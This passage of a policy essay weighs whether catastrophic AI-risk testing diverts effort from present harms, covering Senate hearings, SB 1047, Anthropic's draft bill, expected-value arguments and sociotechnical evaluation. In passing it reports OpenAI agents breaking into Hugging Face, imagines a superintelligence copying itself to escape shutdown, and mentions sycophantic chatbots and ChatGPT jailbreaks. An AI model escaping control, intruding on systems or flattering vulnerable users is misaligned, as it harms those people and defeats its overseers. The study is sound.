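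She writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and at one point gives the figure as ten of sixteen. Her own list of the 21 witnesses is less lopsided. She classes eight of them (38%) purely as technology industry. Another five have a mixed label or used to work in the industry, which brings the share to 62%, but these include some of the industry's critics, such as Yoshua Bengio, an academic who signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and Margaret Mitchell, who had objected to that letter because it passed over present harms. Company executives were most prominent in the first three hearings, on general rules for AI, where five of the nine witnesses came from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft.

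Leach found three recurring ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must build it in an American way. Altman told the senators that OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and cancer, and admitted that current systems could not. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that current systems could not do it. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. The head of a company that detects deepfakes warned against copying China's state-driven regulation.

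None of these ideas is a warning of catastrophe. Leach argues that the promised benefits made any present harm seem acceptable in exchange, and that this pushed aside harms to people such as older Americans, who are especially vulnerable to automated scams. Her study supports the claim that companies helped shape the discussion, but it suggests that they did so mostly by appealing to hope and patriotism. It can't rule out that fear also played a part, because she looked for ideas about technological progress and gives examples of each theme without counting them. Altman did tell the senators that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

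Blumenthal also took the danger seriously. He thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he dismissed a pause because companies were already in a gold rush. His reasoning combines a warning with a claim of inevitability. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, accuses executives of combining the two on purpose and reads their warnings as misdirection. He writes that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stress that their technology is an existential threat while talking as if they were passive witnesses to something that others should prevent. Anyone who accepts that the danger is coming regardless has little reason to ask why these particular companies are building it.

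The evidence that senators lost interest in present liability is weak. One of the six hearings was about journalism, with three of its four witnesses speaking for publishers and broadcasters, and another was about election deepfakes. But no hearing focused mainly on discrimination or labour. To confirm the claim, a critic would need to find a committee or agency that dropped work on such a subject to take up catastrophic risk, and the hearings include no example.

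By October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission had also opened a probe into OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, as AI Central reports. These inquiries followed security failures and may not extend to hiring software or copyright. Still, it is hard to argue that alarm about AI's dangers had kept the authorities away from the companies.

### SB 1047, a catastrophe law that companies opposed

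In 2024 the companies had a chance to support a law that dealt only with catastrophes, California's SB 1047. It would have applied at first to models that cost at least $100 million to train, or $10 million to adapt. The Nation (2024) described these as larger and more expensive than the most powerful models then in existence, so the bill would not have covered products already on sale.

The law professor Lawrence Lessig, who supported the bill, sets out its terms. As Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, explains, developers would have had to adopt and follow safety protocols, including a way to shut a model down, to reduce the risk of "critical harm". That meant one of three things:

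- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cost more than $500 million
- mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage caused by a model acting with limited human oversight

According to the industry-interest argument, companies want laws like this one, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic concluded that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, as Current Affairs' *Surely AI Safety Legislation Is A No-Brainer* recounts.

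Lessig's explanation for the opposition still supports part of the critics' case. Any company building models of that size would have said that it already had safety protocols. The bill would have added whistleblower protection and, eventually, outside auditors, so that someone could check those claims. Lessig thinks the opponents wanted to keep safety optional. On his account, a company can willingly talk about catastrophe and still fight a law about it, because the talk doesn't oblige it to do anything.

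The bill's opponents also used the critics' diversion argument. Members of Congress wrote to the sponsor that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios" and largely ignored demonstrable risks such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. In this dispute, the argument helped the side that included OpenAI, Google and Meta. Lessig replied that nobody should reject a bill about wildfires because it doesn't address floods. He added that California had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many of them about the harms the letter listed.

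Companies can benefit from either framing. Talk of catastrophe may help a company avoid a discrimination law, and talk of discrimination may help one avoid a law on catastrophic risks. This does not mean that ethics researchers were working for the companies.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The best evidence for the critics is a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated to members of Congress in 2026 and Politico published in October. According to CNA's summary, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for a suspension, and the bill would forbid any other federal agency from ordering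 one.

The draft's list of three dangers leaves out many harms. Griffin notes that people have linked chatbots to multiple murders and suicides. Under the draft, no number of such deaths could justify blocking a model, because they don't come from any of the three dangers. Wrongly rejecting a million loan applicants couldn't justify it either.

The threshold of 50 people in Anthropic's draft bill determines when the government may block a model. The article in Zeteo unfairly mocks it as the number of casualties that Anthropic would let a model cause, though a company could still be liable for smaller harms. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, made this point in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft preserves state common law on liability and lets states address matters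 such as child protection and whistleblowing.

The draft would override some state rules, though. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists them as rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and critical incident reporting. Many of these rules, such as California's, are also about catastrophe. So the draft would mostly replace one set of catastrophe rules with another, and it is only weak evidence that such laws displace laws on present harms.

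Anthropic's draft bill is better evidence that officials depend on the companies' expertise. Cimino said that federal policymakers wanted to know what Anthropic's proposals would look like as a bill, and Anthropic wrote one. Under the bill, independent evaluators could take fees from the companies they evaluate, as long as the fees did not depend on the result. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) objects that Anthropic is trying to write its own laws in response to fears that its own staff and executives stirred up. An essay in Prospect traces officials' dependence to an older myth about men so clever that outsiders cannot follow their work. Danger adds to the myth, since building something that might end the world seems to require genius.

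Yet the loudest objections to the draft came from people who think the danger is real. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives, and argues that it might make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates described themselves as "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic said it would revise the text. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, also thought the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he called it "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers had gone.

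Safety advocates thought the draft was soft on catastrophe too. They should have been pleased with it if companies had used catastrophe to win strict rules on that subject and none on others. A simpler explanation for the draft and for the opposition to SB 1047 is that companies prefer light rules on every subject. Anthropic is a partial exception because it had earlier judged that SB 1047's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

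OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill, SB 3444, fits the same explanation. According to The New American, a political magazine citing a report by WIRED, the bill would limit developers' liability for mass harms if they met certain conditions. A developer could qualify by signing an agreement that gave a federal agency access to its model for research and evaluation. Companies would then have a reason to welcome official testing, because agreeing to it would make them harder to sue after a disaster. The protection would not cover the copyright or discrimination claims they already face.

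State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills cover deepfakes and biased decision systems as well as rogue AI, so interest in catastrophic risks did not stop legislators from taking up present harms. The number of bills doesn't measure how strong they are.

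Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive AI law. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* shares the critics' view of doomsday talk but blames the inaction on lawmakers' fear of hampering American innovation and falling behind China. Leach found the same two worries in the Senate hearings.

### The same charge from people who oppose regulation

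Some of the sharpest versions of the industry-interest argument come from people who want fewer rules. Asianet Newsable collected several in September 2026. Andrew Ng, who helped to start Google's AI research group, Google Brain, called extinction fears "much more science fiction than science". He suggested that the industry had played up catastrophe before, partly for publicity and partly to influence regulation, and was probably doing it again. The investor Steve Eisman, known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, said that AI companies had no lasting advantage over competitors and were trying to "manufacture a crisis" that would lead to regulation. In a post quoted by The Nation, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted to frighten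 politicians into making rules that favoured it.

Eisman and Sacks agree with the ethics researchers that the warnings are self-serving, but they worry about competitors whom new rules might shut out. Bender, Hanna and Timnit Gebru worry about workers, people falsely accused and others whom AI already harms, and they want more regulation aimed at those harms. Ng, unlike Eisman and Sacks, accepts that AI carries real risks, including cyberattacks, and wants better testing and safeguards. He objects to extinction scenarios, which is no reason to stop testing whether a model can mount a cyberattack.

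Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown on the grounds that competition and liability already give AI companies enough reason to build safe systems. Gebru thinks that talk of extinction helps companies escape that liability. If she is right, liability gives them less reason to build safe systems than Zuckerberg claims.

His opposition, and that of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is awkward for the claim that catastrophic framing serves the industry as a whole. Huang said that "safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one" and rejected a broad slowdown. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so it would lose customers in a slowdown. The companies had already divided in July 2026 over whether the US should restrict open-weight models. As Masnick (2026) recounts, Nvidia organised a public letter against restrictions. OpenAI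 and Google signed it days late, and Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. Each company's position suits its own interests. The industry-interest argument is therefore stronger when made about one company and one proposal at a time.

### Whether a motive matters

One reply from defenders of the warnings is that many of the people who give them have no company to promote. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, both signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Even the essay in Prospect records that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about AI's dangers. Coxon gave up his job to issue his warning. Kantrowitz writes in Big Technology that speaking out can pay, through podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that campaign against AI, but he doesn't think this makes the warnings false.

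Academics can also repeat the industry's sales pitch. Russell told the Senate in 2023 that AI able to match people at most tasks would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach calculated that this is more than 200 times the value of the US stock market. Russell gave the figure while arguing for regulation, so a person can exaggerate a technology's promise and still be sincerely worried about it.

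The other reply is that a company's motive for making a claim doesn't determine whether the claim is true. A vaccine maker gains when people fear a disease, but the disease may still be deadly. A model either does or doesn't help a novice make a known pathogen, whatever its developer hopes to gain. If a company's interest has distorted its test, another tester can repeat the test and get a different result.

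The critics can accept this and still object, because someone has to choose what to test. The essayist in Prospect says the dispute is about how the danger is framed, not about the numbers. Repeating OpenAI's biology test would expose a mistake in its score, but it would not reveal that nobody had tested the model for unfair lending decisions. Anthropic's draft bill would make the problem worse, since evaluators legally required to report three kinds of danger have little reason to look for others.

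Such a list could also arise because safety researchers sincerely think these dangers are the worst, or because testers choose what they can measure. A company's safety research can cover more than weapons. At Anthropic, Sharma worked on the danger that AI might help bioterrorists, and on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when that harms them. The critics' claim would be stronger if testers with nothing to sell chose very different subjects from the companies. If they chose the same ones, commercial motive would probably not be the main reason.

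## How safety researchers defend catastrophic testing

Academics wrote some of the fullest defences of work on catastrophic AI risk, mostly in response to people who dismissed the extinction warnings. Not all of their arguments apply to capability tests.

### A small chance of an enormous loss

Bengio (2024), in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, accepts that experts disagree about how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. He thinks they can still agree that extinction would be bad enough to need special attention, if only to make sure its probability is tiny. Testing is one way to make sure, so his argument gives even people who expect the tests to find nothing a reason to run them.

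Bengio also puts the burden of proof on those who see no cause for worry. He says nobody currently knows how to ensure that a smarter-than-human AI behaves as its developers intend. Because so much is at stake, he would want very strong evidence before ruling out the danger, and he finds that the sceptics' arguments often fall far short of that standard.

Irreversible harms have a further claim to priority because nobody can learn from the mistake. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) make this point about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. If it threatens human survival, humanity probably gets one chance to respond correctly. By contrast, a hospital that finds its triage software is biased can at least stop using it before it harms more patients.

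This argument does not depend on longtermism, which Gebru and her co-authors objected to in 2023. Häggström still accepts the longtermist case but is less keen on making it in public. He thinks it is simpler to tell people that they and their families could die within years.

Bengio also rejects Richards and colleagues' comparison with Pascal's wager, because he doesn't think the probability of catastrophe is tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction-level harm at 5%.

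In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio suggests multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the harm it would do, and averaging the result over experts' differing estimates. This gives the most worried experts a lot of influence. If nine experts put the chance at one in a million and the tenth expert puts it at 10%, the average is about 1%, almost entirely because of the tenth expert's estimate.

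Critics can accept all this and still reply that a large expected loss doesn't show that spending money on it does any good.

### What the next pound prevents

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a biased hospital triage tool is certain to cause 1,000 deaths over the next ten years unless somebody corrects it. Suppose also a 1 in 1,000 chance that, over the same period, someone uses an AI model to start an epidemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll of the epidemic is 10,000 deaths, ten times that of the triage tool.

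A funder has £1 million to spend on one of these problems. The useful comparison is the number of deaths that the money would prevent:

deaths prevented = chance of the harm × deaths if it happens × share of the risk the money removes

Suppose that £1 million of audits would remove 2% of the harm from the triage tool, which is 20 deaths. Suppose that the same sum spent on catastrophic capability evaluations would remove 0.1% of the epidemic risk, which is 10 expected deaths. The audits are then the better use of the money, although the epidemic is the bigger danger. Small changes to the assumptions reverse the ranking:

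| Change to the example | Chance of epidemic | Share of epidemic risk removed | Deaths prevented by tests | Deaths prevented by audits | Better use of £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 20 | Audits |
| Epidemic is likelier | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 100 | 20 | Tests |
| Tests work better | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 20 | Tests |
| Epidemic is likelier, but tests work worse | 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 10 | 20 | Audits |
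| Earlier audits have fixed the easy errors | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 2 | Tests |

With the original figures for effectiveness, tests and audits are equally good when the chance of the epidemic is 1 in 500. Someone who thinks the triage tool's victims have a stronger claim, because they had less power to begin with, might count each of their deaths twice. Tests and audits would then be equally good when the chance is 1 in 250.

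How much risk a test or audit removes depends on whether a bad result makes the developer add safeguards or hold the model back. If companies ignore the results, even a very likely epidemic is no reason to pay for more testing or auditing.

### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

The example treats the chance of an epidemic as known. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of extinction caused by AI.

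Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory exists for technological progress or for how governments would respond to it. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor show varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. The top quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while the bottom quarter of the forecasters said close to zero. If forecasters disagreed this much about the invented epidemic, their estimates would fall on both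 sides of 1 in 500.

A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster estimates very small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, so she would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing her score worse than the other on one standard measure, and about a trillion on another.

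They also suspect that the published figures are too high, partly because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They care about this because governments use such figures to justify restrictions on people, and a guess can't give citizens the explanation they are entitled to.

Bengio concedes that nobody has a quantitative model of AI risk and that expert polls alone should not decide policy. He still thinks that experts' intuitions count as evidence, and that the possible harm is large enough to justify more work on measuring it. Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, goes further in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), arguing that assigning probabilities to such events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if nobody can estimate the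 risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

Their objection weakens arguments about extinction more than it weakens the case for capability tests. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. Testing whether a model can break into a bank's computers meets that standard because it is useful to the bank regardless of extinction risk. But they oppose restrictions on AI development, so they would probably be less happy with a rule that halts development when a model crosses a threshold.

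### Testing before there are victims

Critics often point out that AI catastrophes have no victims yet. Defenders of testing reply that a test for a catastrophe is useful only before the catastrophe happens, so the lack of victims is no objection to testing.

Bengio adds that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, and nobody knows when AI will match human experts at nearly every mental task. He admits that most AI researchers, himself included, had thought anything like ChatGPT was decades away. A government that waited until the danger was obvious might have no time left to act.

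Swoboda and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues rely on. They expect the later ones to fail, since a superintelligence could hack into weapons systems or copy itself to other machines before anyone switched it off. They have more hope of stopping people from building one, but that would require people to recognise dangerous abilities in time and agree to stop. Capability tests can't bring about that agreement, and Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading lab joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for.

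After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated, compared the incident to a warning shot. In The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, she doubts that there would be another as clear "before it's too late", because later systems could hide their tracks better.

One difficulty with the timing argument is that it applies to any imagined danger, so a lack of past victims can't count against one. An alien invasion would have no victims beforehand either, yet governments don't prepare much for one. Test results could supply the missing evidence if a long run of harmless results made people less worried. But a harmless result reassures testers only a little if, like OpenAI, they treat it as a lower bound on what a model can do.

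Timing is also a reason to test early for present harms. Before selling their classifiers, Microsoft, IBM and Face++ could have found the errors that Gender Shades later reported, and every month of delay exposed more people to them. An ethics researcher can therefore accept the whole argument and also ask for fairness audits before release.

AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on AI's present and near-term effects, takes a position between the two camps in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence gets too much attention when highly capable models already need urgent governance.

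### Whether present harms already have enough protection

Another defence is that catastrophic risks are neglected. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, a forum post listing the usual replies to the diversion argument, says that laws already cover present harms, while few regulations address extinction-level threats. On this view, a pound does more good where few others are spending (see the last row of the table). Swoboda and colleagues give an example from California, where Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047.

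Counts of researchers and papers don't clearly support the claim of neglect. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 purely safety papers and 2,959 purely ethics papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their safety category overstates the work on catastrophe because it includes ordinary engineering, such as keeping a system reliable when its data change. But they left out preprints, where safety researchers publish much of their newest work.

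Critics reply, more convincingly, that a law does little for people who can't use it. An applicant rejected by a biased system may not know that a computer made the decision, let alone be able to prove discrimination. If having a law against a harm meant the harm wasn't neglected, catastrophic misuse wouldn't be neglected either, because making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid was illegal long before AI.

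The neglect argument also gets weaker as more people act on it. By 2026 some of the world's richest companies were testing for catastrophic capabilities, and California required large developers to publish safety frameworks. Someone who funded catastrophic testing in 2020 because nobody else did would have to check whether that was still true.

### Work that helps with both kinds of harm

Häggström asks whether safety and ethics compete for attention at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that each gets 50 units of attention, and safety then rises to 80. If the total stays at 100, ethics falls to 20. But if the alarm about safety brings new people to the whole subject and raises the total to 140, ethics rises to 60. Häggström says that we need evidence to tell which of these happens, and that the few early studies lean towards the second.

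The two fields' methods also overlap. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers who want transparent decisions and safety researchers who study a model's inner workings both face systems that nobody fully understands. The ethics tradition's concern with accountability also has something in common with the safety problem of supervising systems whose work is hard to check.

Häggström's best example is from December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, when users were getting around its safeguards, some to get racist slurs and others to get a recipe for methamphetamine. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who concluded that people who want less racist AI and people who fear killer machines should "get on the same side right away", because the leading companies didn't know how to control their products. A better way of making a model follow its rules would have helped with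 both problems.

In Bengio's political version of the argument, both camps want governments to oversee AI, and the companies and investors who oppose oversight gain when the camps fight. He suggests that regulators could rely on competing non-profits to design capability evaluations and other safeguards. These groups could presumably test for discrimination too.

In practice the two fields have made little use of this overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducible results and weak governance. They had a language model score each paper on how much it engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 59 papers as serious attempts to bridge the fields. The first figure probably exaggerates the split, since a paper on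 a narrow technical question counts as disengaged if it never mentions the other field.

Some measures do help with only one kind of harm. Swoboda and colleagues, who reject the diversion argument overall, accept that there may be trade-offs. Removing biased and abusive material from training data could reduce discrimination but do nothing to stop a system from escaping control. Critics can also point to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's warning that one camp may mention the other's concerns as cover without changing its own methods or priorities. A company might call its whole programme "AI safety", publish a few results on bias, and still base its release decisions on weapons tests alone, so ethics researchers have reason to ask for more than inclusion under that label.

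### The complaint that ethics researchers' demands are hard to test

Some engineers reply that ethics research criticises whole social systems, and that its recommendations are often too general for someone who has to build or train a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. A developer can write questions about growing a pathogen and set a score that triggers extra safeguards, but it is less obvious how to write a test for "justice" or "inclusivity". If the argument is right, testers concentrate on catastrophic capabilities partly because ethics researchers haven't told them what to measure.

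Some recommendations are hard to turn into measurable rules, but others clearly can be. Buolamwini and Gebru reported error rates for four groups of people, and Microsoft could have turned their result into a release rule by setting a maximum gap between the groups. Even a demand that seems vague can be measured. Someone who wants patients to have a say in a hospital's triage tool can check whether the hospital consulted them, how long an appeal takes, and how many appeals succeed. These checks cover more than the model, so a developer's evaluation team may not be the right people to do them, but a hospital or a regulator could.

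Both camps lose part of a broad worry when they turn it into something measurable. In catastrophic testing, this happens through loosely worded thresholds and proxy tasks. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which is about evaluating generative AI as a social and technical system, describes the two camps as stuck in a loop of debates over different values and benchmarks.

A harm that is easy to test for isn't necessarily important. A developer short of time may reasonably start with existing tests, but that doesn't justify leaving the others unwritten.

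### Any cause can distract from another

Bengio says people asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it would take all the attention away from human rights violations. He finds the request odd, since nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet in case they hurt the campaign against child labour. If one cause distracts from another merely by existing, then work on AI bias also distracts from child labour, and the same objection applies to every cause.

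Ethics researchers make the charge more often than safety researchers do, though. Häggström expected to find each side accusing the other, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. The safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about actual work on ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar pattern. Only 32 of the papers in their data tried to discredit the other field, and ethics papers were more prone to do so. Critics can answer that safety researchers already have the public's attention, so they have no need to ask anyone else to be quiet.

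Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the diversion argument from articles and interviews, and find that it relies on much the same effects as the industry-interest argument, from extra hype and investment to laws that deal only with future systems. For each effect, they say, critics would have to show that it exists, that talk of extinction caused it, and that it would take something from work on present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. AI executives are prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in debates about their products, and they usually played down the risks. Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them, as Google did in 2024 when it took its Gemini image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.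 President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses along with more distant dangers.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the diversion argument lacks empirical support. Their paper shows convincingly that critics have assumed a causal link without demonstrating it. It is weaker evidence that no diversion happened, because it relies mostly on examples, and a government can pass a law on deepfakes and still neglect discrimination in hiring. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter.

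The comparison with climate change and child labour also has a weakness. Different ministries and campaign groups deal with those two problems, whereas work on catastrophic capabilities and work on present harms often depend on the same committees, company departments and research funds, so one is more likely to take money from the other.

Häggström thinks the more important question is whether the danger is real. If it is a fantasy, redirecting the money makes sense, but if it is real, telling people to stop talking about it is a mistake. Bengio likewise says he would understand the request for silence if anyone had a strong argument that AI catastrophes are impossible. Gebru refuses to debate this. When someone asked her to debunk an account of the Hugging Face breach, she replied, according to The Nation, that she hadn't spent decades in research to "waste my time to talk about the Cookie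 Monster not being real". But the breach had happened, and researchers could examine the agents' messages.

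## The case for testing both kinds of harm in one programme

A third group of researchers thinks testers don't have to choose between present harms and catastrophes. A model's output usually does damage only when somebody believes it or acts on it, and the amount of damage depends on the hospitals, laws and companies around that person. This applies both to instructions for growing a pathogen and to a wrong entry in a medical record. These researchers therefore think a proper test for either kind of harm has to cover the people and institutions involved as well as the model.

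Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, work this out in most detail. All of them worked at Google DeepMind. They borrow an idea from safety engineering, which grew up in industries that handled hazardous materials under controlled conditions. Engineers there could check each part of a process separately and add up the results. That stops working when software and people interact freely, because an accident can then come from the interaction. Weidinger and colleagues think AI developers still test mostly part by part, and they propose testing at three layers:

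- **Capability:** what the system can produce, and what is in its training data.
- **Human interaction:** how people really use the system, whether it works equally well for all of them, and what it does to them.
- **Systemic impact:** what happens to institutions, the economy and the environment once many people use it.

Misinformation shows how the three layers differ. A capability test can count a model's false statements, but finding out who believes them takes an experiment with people. Whether the falsehoods damage public knowledge depends on things like fact-checkers and trusted news sources, which researchers have to study separately. Testers can work on all three layers at once, and can start some of the systemic impact work before release, for example by studying a comparable technology. Most of the tests that Weidinger and colleagues found in 2023 covered only capability.

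### A companion chatbot and a biological weapon

Weidinger and colleagues list both present and possible future harms, and their methods apply to both. They mark an assistant persuading someone to harm themselves as a harm that has already happened, and help with a new biological hazard as one they anticipate. The first kind could occur when a lonely user turns to a companion chatbot in a crisis, though they don't discuss that case.

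To test the chatbot's capability, testers can write messages like those of a distressed user and see whether the model encourages the person, agrees that everything is hopeless, or suggests getting help. Long conversations are especially important to test because a sycophantic model may start well but end up agreeing with the user. These tests are cheap and repeatable, but testers have to guess what users will say.

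Studying the human interaction is harder. Researchers can't ethically ask people in crisis to use a chatbot they suspect makes crises worse. They can run experiments with volunteers who are not at risk, interview users, or monitor real conversations, which reduces users' privacy. They would also have to follow the same people for a long time, because some harms may appear between sessions. Weidinger and colleagues cite a hypothesis that heavy technology use increases loneliness in this way.

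Some effects are too rare for any such study to detect. If ten million people use the chatbot and each month it worsens a crisis for one user in 100,000, it harms 100 people a month, yet a month-long study of 1,000 users would have a 99% chance of finding no cases. Health authorities might see a change in hospital or crisis-line records, but they would struggle to separate the chatbot's effect from other causes. Weidinger and colleagues cite the link between social media and teenage eating disorders as a harm that was hard to trace even in hindsight.

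They sketch how the three layers would apply to biological weapons. The capability test looks for dangerous biological information in the model's output. At the human interaction layer, testers measure how hard it is for people to misuse that information, which is roughly what an uplift study does. They can also measure the chance that a well-meaning laboratory worker follows the model's instructions and makes a dangerous compound by mistake, which threat models about terrorists leave out. For systemic impact, researchers can model how a new biological hazard might spread.

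| Layer | Chatbot and a user's crisis | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the model encourage or agree with a distressed user? | Does it give accurate and dangerous information? |
| Human interaction | Do users come to depend on it or feel worse over time? | How much better does a novice do with it? Could a careful worker cause an accident? |
| Systemic impact | Do self-harm and calls to crisis lines rise where many people use it? | How far would a pathogen spread before anyone stopped it? |

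The questions are similar, but evidence is easier to get for present harms. Researchers can study records of real injuries from a chatbot on sale, but they can't observe the spread of a weapon that doesn't exist. The two kinds of harm also require different experts, since a psychologist who understands suicidal users knows little about growing pathogens. The plans for testing them are therefore much more alike than the experiments.

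The two kinds of testing can share access to the model before release and the meeting at which somebody decides whether to release it. The meeting matters more, because if results about distressed users reached the same decision-makers as results about weapons, under rules with the same force, either could delay a product. Weidinger and colleagues say that evaluation is pointless without real consequences. They want evaluators to be separate from the people who build the system and some tests kept secret from developers, who might otherwise train the model to pass them.

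### Present harms that add up to a catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) gives a different reason for joining the two subjects. She thinks some present harms could be early stages of a catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh starts from the usual separation between the two kinds of harm. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his worries were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh calls the view behind such remarks the decisive hypothesis, in which a very advanced AI system causes an abrupt, enormous event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken the systems that societies depend on, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change works in a similar way, through individually minor emissions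 that add up to a large total.

Her illustration is set in 2040, when deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack infrastructure. Governments watch everyone, people have stopped trusting institutions, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI systems single out some groups for unfair scrutiny. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Countries busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

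Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how the effects of COVID-19 spread from one region to economies and supply chains everywhere. The example supports her claim that shocks travel fast, but it supports the claim that a collapse would be permanent less well, because most of those economies and supply chains recovered.

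She answers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects by arguing that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and computer simulations. Her paper gives reason to study accumulation as a possibility, but it doesn't estimate how likely the scenario is or address how to tell when a society is close to the critical point.

The scenario supports testing for both kinds of harm. Its trigger is a huge cyberattack, a threat that catastrophic capability evaluations already cover. The attack does so much damage because earlier harms, such as surveillance and deepfakes, have weakened society, which tests of cyber capability alone would not detect. Audits of those earlier harms alone would miss the attack. Kasirzadeh suggests central oversight of the most advanced AI, together with bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators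 watch for risks to the whole system.

Ethics researchers may be uncomfortable with this alliance. Kasirzadeh says that not all social harms have existential implications, so her argument adds no weight to harms that stay small. The errors that Gender Shades reported would be unfair to darker-skinned women even if they never endangered anybody else. A programme that tested for present harms only as warning signs of collapse would leave out many of the harms that critics care about.

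### How separate the two traditions are

A joint programme would need people who can work across both fields. Two studies tried to measure how many there are.

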